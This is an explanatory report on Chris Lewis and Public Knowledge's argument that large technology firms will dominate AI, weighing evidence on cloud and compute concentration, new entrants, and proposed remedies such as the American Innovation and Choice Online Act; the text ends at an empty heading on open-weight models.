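# Chris Lewis and Public Knowledge on AI, market concentration and competition policy

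## Who is Chris Lewis, and where do his views on AI competition come from?

Chris Lewis is the president and chief executive of Public Knowledge, a non-profit organisation in Washington, D.C., that works on internet, communications and copyright policy. He and his colleagues argue that the largest technology companies can extend their dominance of the internet to artificial intelligence, because they already control much of the computing power, data and cloud services that AI depends on. They also argue that antitrust lawsuits alone will not prevent this, and that new laws and a specialised federal regulator are needed too.

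Lewis came to AI competition through politics and telecommunications. He worked in the Senate for Edward Kennedy, then spent more than three years at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable networks. According to The Hill's *Public Knowledge hires FCC's Christopher Lewis*, he became deputy director of its office of legislative affairs and advised its chairman, Julius Genachowski, on political strategy. His work there included privacy, radio spectrum licensing, the National Broadband Plan and net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike.

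Lewis first ran Public Knowledge's day-to-day lobbying of Congress and the agencies for seven years, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Chris Lewis*. He succeeded Gene Kimmelman as chief executive in July 2019. Axios' *Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C* (2019) described the group as a leading progressive voice on net neutrality, broadband and antitrust.

Lewis still appears to be president and CEO of Public Knowledge. The organization's *Our Team* page, which has a 2026 copyright date, lists him in that role. The evidence that he still held it in the autumn is weaker. The trade news site Broadband Breakfast tagged an October story about two new hires, *Public Knowledge Expands Broadband Team* (Krishnan, 2026), with Lewis's name.

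### Public Knowledge and its funders

Gigi Sohn, David Bollier and Laurie Racine founded Public Knowledge in 2001. Copyright took up much of its early work, including a Senate bill that would in effect have made technology companies police copying for rights holders. Sohn recalled in Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Celebrates 20 Years of Helping Congress Get a Clue* (2021) that the group would ally with anybody. It sided with internet providers on copyright but opposed them on telecommunications.

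Public Knowledge's *Mission Statement* commits the group to free expression, an open internet, and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. AI is not in the statement, but the group now lists "Trustworthy AI" among its issues, alongside broadband access, spectrum policy and net neutrality. The October 2026 hires were for broadband policy and government affairs, so the older work is still a funding priority.

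Charitable foundations supply most of that budget. The Ford Foundation gave $300,000 or more in 2024, and its records show a further general grant of $900,000 for April 2025 to March 2027. Companies supply part of the rest. Public Knowledge lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as giving $100,000 or more each in 2024, and Amazon as giving $25,000 or more. AT&T, T-Mobile and TikTok each gave at least $50,000, as did DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, and Proton, which sells private email.

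The group accepts no more than 10 per cent of its annual budget from any single corporation. That cap does not limit what the technology industry gives in total, and the published donor tiers show only the minimum size of each gift. Lewis has asked Congress for laws that would restrain Google, Meta and Amazon, which is evidence against the idea that their money buys his opinions. The smaller technology donors give more reason for scepticism, because some of them stand to gain from rules that make Google treat rivals fairly. The donor list does not show whether any donor has influenced a position.

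### The AI stack

People who work on competition in AI usually picture the industry as a stack of four layers. The bottom layer is chips, mostly specialised processors like those Nvidia designs. The second is cloud computing, where companies fill data centres with those chips and rent out the processing power, or compute. Developers use that compute to train and run the third layer, foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that others can build on. The top layer is applications, the products people use directly.

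*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, uses ChatGPT to show how the layers fit together. ChatGPT is an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. Each layer generally depends on the ones below it, so a company that controls a lower layer has some power over everyone in the layers above.

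Google operates at all four layers. It designs its own AI chips, rents out cloud computing, develops the Gemini models, and places AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Amazon and Microsoft also operate at every layer. Economists call this vertical integration. It is common and often efficient, because a company that makes its own inputs does not pay a supplier's margin. Problems arise when outsiders need the same inputs. A start-up that builds a product on Gemini and runs it in Google's cloud is paying a supplier that may also sell a rival product. Google could then favour its own version, a practice known as self-preferencing.

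### Antitrust law, and rules set in advance

The United States has three main federal antitrust statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolisation and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing. Being large is legal, and a company may win a monopoly with a better product, but it may not gain or keep one by shutting rivals out. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, which lets the government try to block a deal before it does harm. It also restricts some exclusive contracts and generally stops one person from sitting on the boards of competing companies. The Federal Trade Commission Act, from the same year, created the FTC and bans unfair methods of competition. Congress later extended the ban to unfair or deceptive practices, which is why the FTC deals with privacy and fraud as well as competition.

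The FTC shares enforcement of these laws with the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). The DOJ enforces the Sherman Act and, unlike the FTC, can bring criminal charges, for example against a price-fixing cartel. The FTC enforces the FTC Act, which covers most of the same conduct as the Sherman Act. Both enforce the Clayton Act. Companies planning a large merger must notify both agencies, which then agree on who will investigate, usually the one that knows the industry better. In the major technology cases, the DOJ sued Google and the FTC sued Facebook. State attorneys general and injured businesses can also sue.

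These laws mostly work through lawsuits, which take time. In a monopolisation case, the government has to define a market, prove that the defendant has monopoly power in it, and prove that the defendant used improper means to get or keep that power. If the government succeeds, the judge then decides the antitrust remedy, meaning what the company must do or stop doing. The DOJ sued Google over search in October 2020 and won its ruling in August 2024. A second federal judge found that Google also held an illegal monopoly in advertising technology. Hendrix (2026) pointed out in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that neither judge broke the company up.

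Ex ante rules are duties that a legislature or regulator sets in advance for a whole class of companies. Enforcers only have to show that a company broke the rule, without proving a monopoly each time. Net neutrality was one such rule, and Ramzanali and Rajan want something similar for foundation models. Their proposal would bar model developers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in price, speed or quality, and would count a developer's own products as customers.

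Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran by default on an Anthropic model. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy it. To win a monopolisation case over this, a plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was close to getting it. Under a neutrality rule, the question would be whether Anthropic had a reasonable ground for treating Windsurf differently.

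Rules written in advance also have drawbacks, because a legislature has to guess which conduct will do harm. It may ban something useful or write a rule that soon becomes outdated as the technology changes. A court, by contrast, can examine the facts of a particular case. Lewis wants both advance rules and case-by-case enforcement, and he draws his reasons largely from the history of the telephone.

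### What Lewis has said, and when

The record of Lewis's views on AI competition is short, and it includes testimony that does not discuss AI markets. On 7 March 2023 he testified to the Senate's competition policy subcommittee at a hearing on dominant digital platforms, such as search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. The testimony contains his fullest account of why antitrust law falls short, but applying that account to AI means arguing by analogy.

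Lewis (2023), in *Testimony of Chris Lewis*, gave the senators two reasons. Some problems, such as the misuse of personal data, would remain even if platforms competed harder. Competition is also unusually hard to create in these markets, because a service that already has the most users attracts still more. He still supported the government's cases against Google and Facebook. Public Knowledge also blames the growth of the largest platforms on decades of unfriendly court precedents and sceptical judges, along with lax enforcement.

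Lewis cited as his precedent the breakup of the Bell System, AT&T's near-monopoly of American telephone service. The DOJ brought that case under the Sherman Act, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Lewis told the senators that the FCC had been critical to the result because its involvement gave the judge more remedies to choose from. He argued that an expert regulator can check a defendant's factual claims, supply the rules a remedy depends on, and fix the remedy later if it falls short.

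That is a fair reading of the episode, but the FCC had been regulating AT&T for half a century by the time of the breakup. The Bell case is good evidence that an experienced agency can help a court, but weaker evidence that a new agency could, since it would have to learn the industry first.

Lewis addressed AI directly in November 2023, in a written statement for one of the AI Insight Forums, which Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues convened to prepare for legislation. The session was about privacy and liability, so little of the statement is about competition. Lewis asked first for a comprehensive federal privacy law. He wrote that such a law would also encourage competition in AI, since the largest companies held a monopoly on computing resources and personal data.

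He was also wary of treating AI as a separate area of law. Lewis advised Congress to use existing laws where they already cover a harm, and he cited copyright as a field in which courts had already worked out a balance. He thanked four colleagues for their contributions, including Harold Feld, the group's senior vice president, so the documents that carry Lewis's name are partly collective work.

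Much of Public Knowledge's detailed argument about AI markets is in filings that its staff wrote in March 2024 and March 2025. Lewis leads the organisation, but the filings are evidence of its views rather than personal statements by him.

Lewis spoke for himself at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 8 December 2025. The other speakers included Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, and Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), Wheeler warned that three companies controlled two-thirds of the country's cloud computing capacity and that Congress had only a "small window" to act. Kornbluh said that the light regulation of the early internet had become a giant loophole as the platforms grew.

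Lewis blamed federal inaction on "a lack of political will". He said Washington already had principles it could apply to digital platforms and AI, and he named four from telecommunications: universal service, privacy, open access and competition. Universal service means that everyone should be able to get an affordable connection, wherever they live. Privacy duties limit what a carrier may do with its customers' records. Open access requires a network's owner to let others use it on fair terms.

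Lewis's four principles overlap heavily with five "fundamentals" for the future of the telephone system that Feld had drawn up at Public Knowledge years earlier. Feld's five were service to all Americans, interconnection and competition, consumer protection, reliability, and public safety. He explained them in a podcast interview indexed on Community Networks' *public knowledge* page. Lewis starts by asking what the public should get from an essential service, and competition is only one of the answers, whereas someone trained in antitrust tends to start by asking whether a company has broken the law.

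At Brookings he also said that consumers experience the internet "as all the layers together". He meant infrastructure, protocols (the technical rules by which networks exchange data) and applications. These differ from the four layers of the AI stack, but his point also applies to AI. A person whose chatbot is slow or expensive, or mishandles private data, does not know or care whether the cloud provider, the model developer or the company that built the application is at fault. Lewis concluded that the layers need a single policy framework. That is a good argument for overseeing every layer, but it does not show that every layer needs the same rules, since a shortage of chips and a misleading chatbot are very different problems.

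Lewis also said that communities had no protection from harms to information or from the local effects of data centres, including where companies build them and how much energy they use. He said AI should not expand without "a framework and a long-term regulatory solution" that spreads its benefits beyond the major cloud providers.

Public Knowledge kept to the same themes in 2026, calling for a federal framework for AI in one commentary and, in the headline of another, blaming weak remedies in the Google search case for giving the company an advantage in AI.

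Political will may not be what has been missing. In 2023 Lewis told senators that several technology bills had strong bipartisan support but none had passed. Congress may have lacked the will to pass them, or members may have liked the bills' aim but disagreed about the downsides, in which case more will would not have been enough.

The next Congress will be a better test than the last. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a concern for them. So far the incoming committee chairs have mainly promised investigations, which need only a committee majority. The laws that Lewis wants would have to pass both chambers and avoid or override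 a presidential veto.

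## Why do they think AI will entrench the largest technology firms?

The laws Lewis wants are based on his prediction that the companies that already dominate the internet will dominate AI too, for many of the same reasons. In his 2023 testimony, he listed the main sources of their power over digital markets in general. One was vertical integration, and another was conglomerate integration, where one company owns many seemingly unrelated products, such as a video site and a phone operating system. Platforms may also control a bottleneck between consumers and the things they want. Many benefit from network effects, which make a service more useful to each user as others join.

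Markets with strong network effects tend to tip, meaning that once one company pulls clearly ahead, most of the remaining users follow. This is one reason Lewis doubts that antitrust cases alone can restore competition.

Integration clearly carries over to AI. Google has built its Gemini models into search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, as Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Network effects carry over less well, because a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when a friend starts using it. The case that AI will entrench the largest firms therefore depends mostly on data and computing power.

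### The data feedback loop

In his November 2023 statement to the Senate's AI forum, Lewis argued that the largest companies have an advantage in first-party data, which a company collects from people using its own services. They own the platforms where this happens, while start-ups generally have to get data through intermediaries. Lewis described a "self-reinforcing feedback loop" in which a bigger platform collects more data, which helps the company improve its products and attract more users, who supply more data. He also wrote that it had become nearly impossible to develop AI without using the largest companies' systems at some point.

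The loop describes search engines well. Google learns from its users' behaviour which results are useful, so more searches lead to better results. Abbott and Marar of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reject the same argument for AI in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, but even they accept that Google improves its search results this way.

The link in the loop between user data and a better product is weak for foundation models. Developers have trained many leading models largely on material from the public web. Private records of what people searched for or bought help a company target advertisements, but they probably teach a model little about chemistry or contract law. User data may matter more later, when developers refine a model using people's reactions to its answers. The most useful data would then come from a chatbot's own users, and OpenAI had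 plenty of those without owning a search engine or a social network.

Public Knowledge has also made a different argument about data. Garcia (2025), its senior policy counsel, told the White House science office that good datasets are expensive and carry a risk of copyright lawsuits, so only "the biggest (or most reckless) companies" can get the data they need. This is more convincing for AI than Lewis's loop because it does not depend on personal data making models better. But the winners would be different, because any company that can pay for licences and lawyers would have the advantage, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

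### Computing power as a barrier

Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, that AI markets have "extremely high barriers to entry". Only a few companies have enough computing power to build one of the best models from scratch. A start-up without its own data centres needs what they called a special relationship with a cloud provider, which may be developing a rival model.

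Garcia made the point again a year later. He described the cost of training the most advanced models as one of the industry's primary bottlenecks, and noted that the leading companies were spending billions on their own data centres. He argued that smaller companies and universities could not keep up, which would leave the industry to consolidate "at the whims of Big Tech hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

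Garcia compared this with the history of broadband. The government paid for much of the early research behind the internet, but private companies came to own much of the physical network. In his account, American consumers ended up with few providers, slow speeds and high prices.

The comparison with broadband is imperfect because cloud providers are more exposed to competition than a local broadband monopoly. An AI developer can rent computing power from a data centre in another state, but a broadband company has to run another line to a house to compete for that customer.

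### What the argument has to prove

Lewis and his colleagues claim that a few companies control the inputs to AI, that this control keeps rivals out, and that it will continue to do so. Evidence for one of these claims does not prove the others.

Market shares can show whether control is concentrated but not whether anyone is excluded, because a company with a large share may still sell to every customer on fair terms. Evidence of exclusion would show that capable developers could not get computing power or data, or got them later or at a higher price than the supplier's own teams. Showing that exclusion will last would take several years of evidence that shares stayed stable as the technology changed, or that customers found it too costly to switch.

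Public Knowledge's staff tend to go straight from concentration to entrenchment, which leaves the middle of the argument thin.

### Who controls the cloud and the chips?

At Brookings in December 2025, Tom Wheeler said three companies had two-thirds of American cloud computing capacity. The summary above Broadband Breakfast's report of the event changed this to two-thirds of "AI compute". Five weeks later, in the speech *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation*, Wheeler (2026) applied the figure to the whole world, with a link to a web page of cloud statistics. The published version, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), also gives the world figure.

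The number probably began as a measure of revenue. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 per cent of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* gives the same share for each company and puts the total at two-thirds of cloud revenues. Revenue is not the same as capacity, and Synergy's figure is worldwide, so it does not support a claim about the United States alone.

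Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported Synergy's figures for a year later:

| Company | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The three leaders' combined share has fallen slightly, to 61 per cent. The market grew by 55 per cent in a year to $168 billion for the quarter. Amazon lost three points and Google gained three, which suggests that the leaders compete with one another. Among the newcomers, SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, has 3 per cent, while Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have 2 per cent each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects some consolidation and thinks many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit.

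Cloud spending also includes a lot of ordinary business computing, so the ownership of AI chips is a better test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their share had been 63 per cent in early 2024, so ownership became more concentrated even as new developers entered the market.

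Google has the strongest position. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia. Nvidia also depends on them, since its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

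Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. Other users therefore had much of the capacity, and a new developer could in principle outbid some of them for it.

Public Knowledge is right that a few companies control most of the supply of computing power. Lewis called this a "monopoly" in 2023, which is too strong a word for five companies that compete with each other. He offered no comparable measure for data.

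### Can newcomers get in?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that rivals can enter the AI market. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, cited both in *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee*, when he told a subcommittee in April 2025 that the AI industry was "highly competitive". He argued that the large technology companies were also competing hard with each other at every layer of the AI stack.

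Abbott and Marar report that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors in September 2023, but that by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced models that beat the original version. They also report that ChatGPT had 61 per cent of chatbot use in December 2025, against less than 15 per cent for Gemini. Such figures vary with the method, and another estimate of Gemini's share for the same month, covering only the United States, was below 6 per cent. In either case, Google was not in the lead despite its enormous store of user data.

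Even people who want tighter regulation now describe the market in similar terms. In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models. Anthropic and OpenAI began as start-ups. If Lewis's feedback loop were decisive, Meta would be more likely than Anthropic to be on that list.

Abbott and Marar attribute this to the range of data available. Developers can use open collections such as Common Crawl, which covers 50 billion web pages, or license material from its owners. They can also generate synthetic data, which imitates real data. Extra data becomes less useful after a certain point, and the right data can be more useful than a larger amount. For example, a facial recognition system for a big city should work better after training on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one sex or race.

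They admit that developers have already used much of the public web, and that relying too heavily on synthetic data can make a model worse. Still, Lewis's statement does not account for the start-ups that succeeded without a platform. Garcia's version is stronger, because only companies that can afford licensed data can buy it.

This dispute is partly about what "barrier to entry" means. Public Knowledge uses the phrase for anything that makes entry hard. Abbott and Marar count a cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be if the government stepped in. By that standard, the high price of data or chips is an ordinary business cost, not a barrier, as long as investors will back a promising newcomer.

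Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California and another critic of regulation, comes closer to Public Knowledge on whether investors will do so. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, suggests that venture capitalists may be unwilling to put up such large sums at such high risk. He thinks OpenAI may have needed a cloud company or similar partner to enter the market. He also doubts that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its chatbot for a few million dollars, and puts the total at about $500 million, counting development and infrastructure.

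That is close to what Garcia and colleagues meant by special relationships, but Barnett sees the relationships as a solution. He says cloud companies and start-ups both gain by working together, because cloud companies are good at raising money and building data centres and start-ups are good at inventing things. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI from 2019 onwards. Barnett argues that without such deals, only the large platforms might have been able to build these models. He asks anyone who objects to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI to describe another way an independent developer could have entered the market as quickly.

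This is the hardest objection for Public Knowledge. Its staff name alternatives, mainly openly available models and public computing centres, but neither existed on the necessary scale in 2019.

Barnett also looks at the terms of the deal and concludes that if Microsoft meant to lock up OpenAI's technology, it failed. OpenAI first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the companies replaced that with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply any new computing power. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and by then OpenAI had signed agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. Microsoft had no vote in how OpenAI was run, and it had also invested in competing developers such as Mistral.

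He accepts that a powerful company can shut out a rival in this way. His example is Microsoft in the 1990s, which included a free browser in Windows and made deals that kept Netscape's browser out of the main distribution channels. But he thinks the facts about OpenAI are different. Public Knowledge's two filings on AI do not address this point, because they do not examine the terms of any partnership. The staff wrote both before Microsoft gave up its last exclusive right.

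### How dependent are OpenAI and Anthropic?

An AI company with several suppliers of computing power is better off than one with a single supplier, but it still depends on them. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic got almost all their computing power from hyperscalers and other cloud companies. OpenAI's came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it directly, so Anthropic has to buy an essential input from a rival that owns part of it.

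Both developers want more computing power of their own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. It would then need to rent less, but would still depend on Google for the hardware. Anthropic's 2 per cent share of the cloud market does not show whether it owns the machines it uses, because that share measures revenue from cloud services.

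OpenAI's dependence on a single backer for funding has fallen faster. Barnett lists Microsoft as the only investor in OpenAI's $10 billion round in 2023, one of 15 in its 2024 round and one of 16 in its 2025 round.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Public Knowledge makes. Newcomers can enter and grow very large, but the most successful ones have needed at least one of a handful of cloud companies to do it. Those companies could use that position to hold back a competitor. But the evidence includes no example of a cloud provider refusing computing power to an AI developer, or charging it unfairly, to protect its own model. The clearest case of a supplier cutting off a customer is still that of Windsurf, whose supplier was the AI developer Anthropic.

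### Will the advantage last?

Barnett directly answers Lewis's most important point here, the one about tipping. He argues that market shares mean little in such a young industry, and that specialised models have room to compete with general ones. He also points out that technology leaders have often fallen quickly. Nokia's Symbian system ran on 37 per cent of the world's mobile phones in early 2009 and 4 per cent five years later.

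That example is less reassuring than it looks. Apple and Google replaced Nokia, so very large companies still controlled the market.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are stronger evidence against lasting control. Barnett argues that free models draw developers away from paid ones and help new competitors to enter. DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 chatbot partly from open models by Meta and Alibaba, and Abbott and Marar report that it performed comparably to leading models such as OpenAI's. Chinese companies owned only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, although they can also rent it abroad. A developer can evidently come close to the leading models without owning anything like a hyperscaler's data centres, although DeepSeek did draw on models that two very large companies had paid to build.

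Costs are falling as well. Abbott and Marar credit DeepSeek with much lower training costs, which it achieved through engineering choices that other developers can copy because it released its code and weights. This helps developers who are trying to catch up, but it is less relevant to the barrier Garcia described, which is the cost of training the most advanced models. That cost can keep rising even as it becomes cheaper to match an existing model.

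Public Knowledge's own staff anticipated some of this in 2024, when Garcia and colleagues wrote that small models could already rival the largest ones, that more of them would run on consumers' own devices, and that foundation models might multiply rapidly. They added that the industry might not stay organised around foundation models and the cloud. They made these points to warn regulators against treating foundation models as a special category, but if they were right, the high barriers they described in the same document may not last.

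So far, though, most customers have not chosen cheap alternatives. In the published version of his Brussels speech, Wheeler cited research which found that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. Price partly explains the revenue figure, since open models usually cost less, but the usage figure is harder to explain that way. Wheeler blamed lock-in, in which developers write their applications around one provider's system and then find it expensive to move. He wrote that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how customers reached GPT-3.5. Abbott and Marar reply that companies can design software to work with several models, which is true of companies that plan for it from the start.

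Lewis may be right that whoever controls an essential input will control the market, but if that control lasts, it may not belong only to the companies he had in mind. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme, had built their business around AI, and nearly all of those depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Customers spent more than $37 billion on access to models that year, three times as much as the year before.

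Whether concentration is doing any harm is also disputed. Coniglio argued that it can benefit consumers when it comes from lower costs, and that it can give companies more reason to innovate. But he did not think that technology markets always correct themselves, and told the subcommittee that "antitrust still matters". Garcia and colleagues had written that a market entrenched in favour of incumbents is less innovative. That claim is hard to reconcile with how quickly AI has improved and become cheaper.

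Lewis gave a better reply in his 2023 testimony, where he argued that a company trying to win market share has more reason to disrupt an industry than one that already leads it. The history of AI search fits this argument well, since Google and Microsoft added chatbots to their search services after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But OpenAI had the backing of Microsoft's money and data centres when it launched ChatGPT, which is Barnett's point.

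## What remedies do they propose, and would they work?

Most of the remedies Lewis supports predate the current AI boom. Members of Congress wrote them for search engines, app stores and social networks. In his November 2023 statement to the Senate's AI forum, Lewis argued that rules on self-preferencing, discrimination and interoperability would also reduce the power that the largest companies gain from the data in their AI systems. His colleagues have since proposed remedies specifically for AI, such as public computing centres.

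### Rules against self-preferencing

A company that owns a popular platform can win customers for its other products without improving those products, for example by ranking them first in search results or making them the default on a phone. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) would stop the largest platforms from doing this where it harms competition. The Open App Markets Act would set similar rules for app stores. This matters for AI because chatbots reach many phone users through app stores owned by Apple and Google, which have their own assistants.

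At the 2023 Senate hearing *Reining in Dominant Platforms*, Lewis said these rules would also encourage new companies to enter the market, because they would know they had a fair chance of reaching consumers.

Neither bill has become law. House and Senate committees approved versions of AICOA in 2021 and 2022, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), but both died amid strong opposition from technology companies. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, reintroduced the bill on 10 June 2026. Its endorsers include Public Knowledge, Mozilla and Y Combinator, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*. The committee does not appear to have voted on it since, and the bill will expire when this Congress ends in early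 January 2027.

The new version would make cases easier for the government to win than under the Sherman Act. The government would not have to prove that a company had a monopoly. In a general case of self-preferencing, it would have to show material harm to competition, which the bill defines as any actual or reasonable risk of harm that is more than trivial. For several other practices, such as denying rivals access to features of an operating system, the company would have to prove that it had done no such harm.

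Courts would also aim to reach a judgment within a year, whereas the DOJ waited nearly four years for its ruling against Google over search. Fines would range from 1 to 10 per cent of a company's American revenue during the violation.

### Does AICOA reach AI?

The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* would cover some AI products, though it never mentions AI. Its definition of an online platform includes digital assistants and services that let people search a large volume of information. To be covered, a platform must have an owner with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion. It must also have either monthly users equal to 34 per cent of Americans over 12, which is about 95 million people, or paying subscribers in 34 per cent of households.

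Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the companies AICOA would restrict. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so the bill would not have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut off its access.

The bill would have the most effect on AI features inside existing platforms. Google could not rank its own AI products above rivals' in search unless it applied neutral standards to both. It would generally have to give competing assistants the same access to an Android phone's features as Gemini has. The Gemini chatbot might itself count as a covered platform, because the bill adds together the users of similar platforms under one owner. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot and a search engine are similar enough.

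The bill probably doesn't cover cloud computing, which is a serious gap because much of Lewis's argument depends on computing power. The user test counts individual people, but cloud providers mainly serve businesses. The previous version, the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2023), had an alternative test of 100,000 business users, which a large cloud provider could have met more easily, but the 2026 version drops that test.

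The sponsors have also tried to reassure AI developers by promising, in the Senate Judiciary Committee fact sheet *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, that the bill does not let enforcers "dictate AI development". The bill has no clause to that effect, and an order to give rival assistants equal access to a phone could well change how Apple or Google designs its own assistant.

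### The European comparison

Public Knowledge's *Stuck at the Start* calls for rules like those in the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets duties in advance for the largest "gatekeeper" platforms. It cites South Korea and Brazil as evidence that the approach is spreading, but it also reports that South Korea withdrew its closest equivalent under American pressure and that Brazil had not yet passed its bill.

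Opponents of AICOA also compare it with Europe's rules, which they argue have delayed new products and made existing ones worse. More than 30 groups and individuals make this argument in ITIF's *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S.4746)* (2026), a letter they signed to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee. They also object that the bill selects companies by size, whether or not they have market power, and generally presumes that their conduct is harmful.

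Their figures are weak evidence about the DMA. The letter cites a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays linked to regulation. But the DMA does not apply in the UK, and the survey's title refers to AI regulations in general. The trade association that ran the survey also signed the letter. Another industry estimate puts the cost of complying with the DMA at about $200 million a year for each American gatekeeper, which is roughly 0.1 per cent of the revenue at which AICOA would apply to a company.

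Opponents also say that competition in AI has made the bill unnecessary. CCIA's *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026), an article by a technology trade association, opens with a House report from six years earlier that described the largest platforms as entrenched and unassailable. ITIF and its co-signers wrote that AI proves digital markets are thriving. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that a newcomer can build a leading model, but it is much weaker evidence that one can replace a phone's operating system or an app store, the products AICOA mainly covers.

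A better objection is that the bill could ban features people like. *Reintroduced American Innovation and Choice Online Act would harm consumers*, a statement from the centre-right R Street Institute, argues that the practices AICOA condemns are the product integrations that make search engines and phones more convenient. In April 2026 a California Senate committee declined to advance a similar state bill. According to ITIF, legislators there worried that separating Google Maps from search would divert customers from hotels and restaurants to large booking sites.

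This objection matters more for AI as companies build assistants into email, calendars and phones. It is also stronger against the 2026 text than against the 2023 version, which let a company defend conduct that maintained or substantially improved a platform's core functions. The 2026 text omits that general defence. It still protects conduct necessary for safety, privacy or security, but the company must prove this by clear and convincing evidence and produce records from the time of the decision or earlier.

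Even some supporters want changes. Slover (2026), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, praised the bill but told its sponsors that the revisions needed a fresh review to make sure they were clear and workable.

### Interoperability

Lewis also supports the ACCESS Act, which would make the largest platforms work with competing services. In 2023 he gave the example of social media, where people who dislike a platform's moderation stay because their friends are there. If they could leave and still talk to those friends, they would have much less reason to stay.

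Chatbot users do not have this problem, but a long record of conversations and preferences may keep them with one chatbot, because a rival would need months to rebuild it. A right to move that record would make switching easier, although past conversations hold users less strongly than friends do.

AICOA would let businesses take data they generate on a covered platform to another service. But a company that has built its product around one model also has to rewrite instructions, test the results and retrain staff before it can use another. Data portability does little to reduce that work, which is probably a bigger obstacle to switching than moving the data.

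### Privacy law as competition policy

The privacy law Lewis wanted in 2023 was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan House proposal. Its central rule, data minimisation, would let a company use only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose. People could also see, correct and delete what a company held about them. Lewis argued that the law would weaken the data feedback loop that favours large platforms, though he said it was not a "cure-all" for competition.

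The same rule could hurt newcomers. Lewis himself said that start-ups generally depend on intermediaries for data, so a law restricting the sale and transfer of personal data could cut off their main source. Google, by contrast, could still collect whatever it needed to run search or Gmail. Lewis did not explain why the damage to incumbents would be greater.

Deletion rights in a privacy law would help competition a little, because they apply to data that large companies already hold. But foundation models seem to depend less on personal data than search and advertising do, so even a strict law might not change who can build these models. There are better reasons to want a privacy law than increasing competition in AI.

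### Open-weight models

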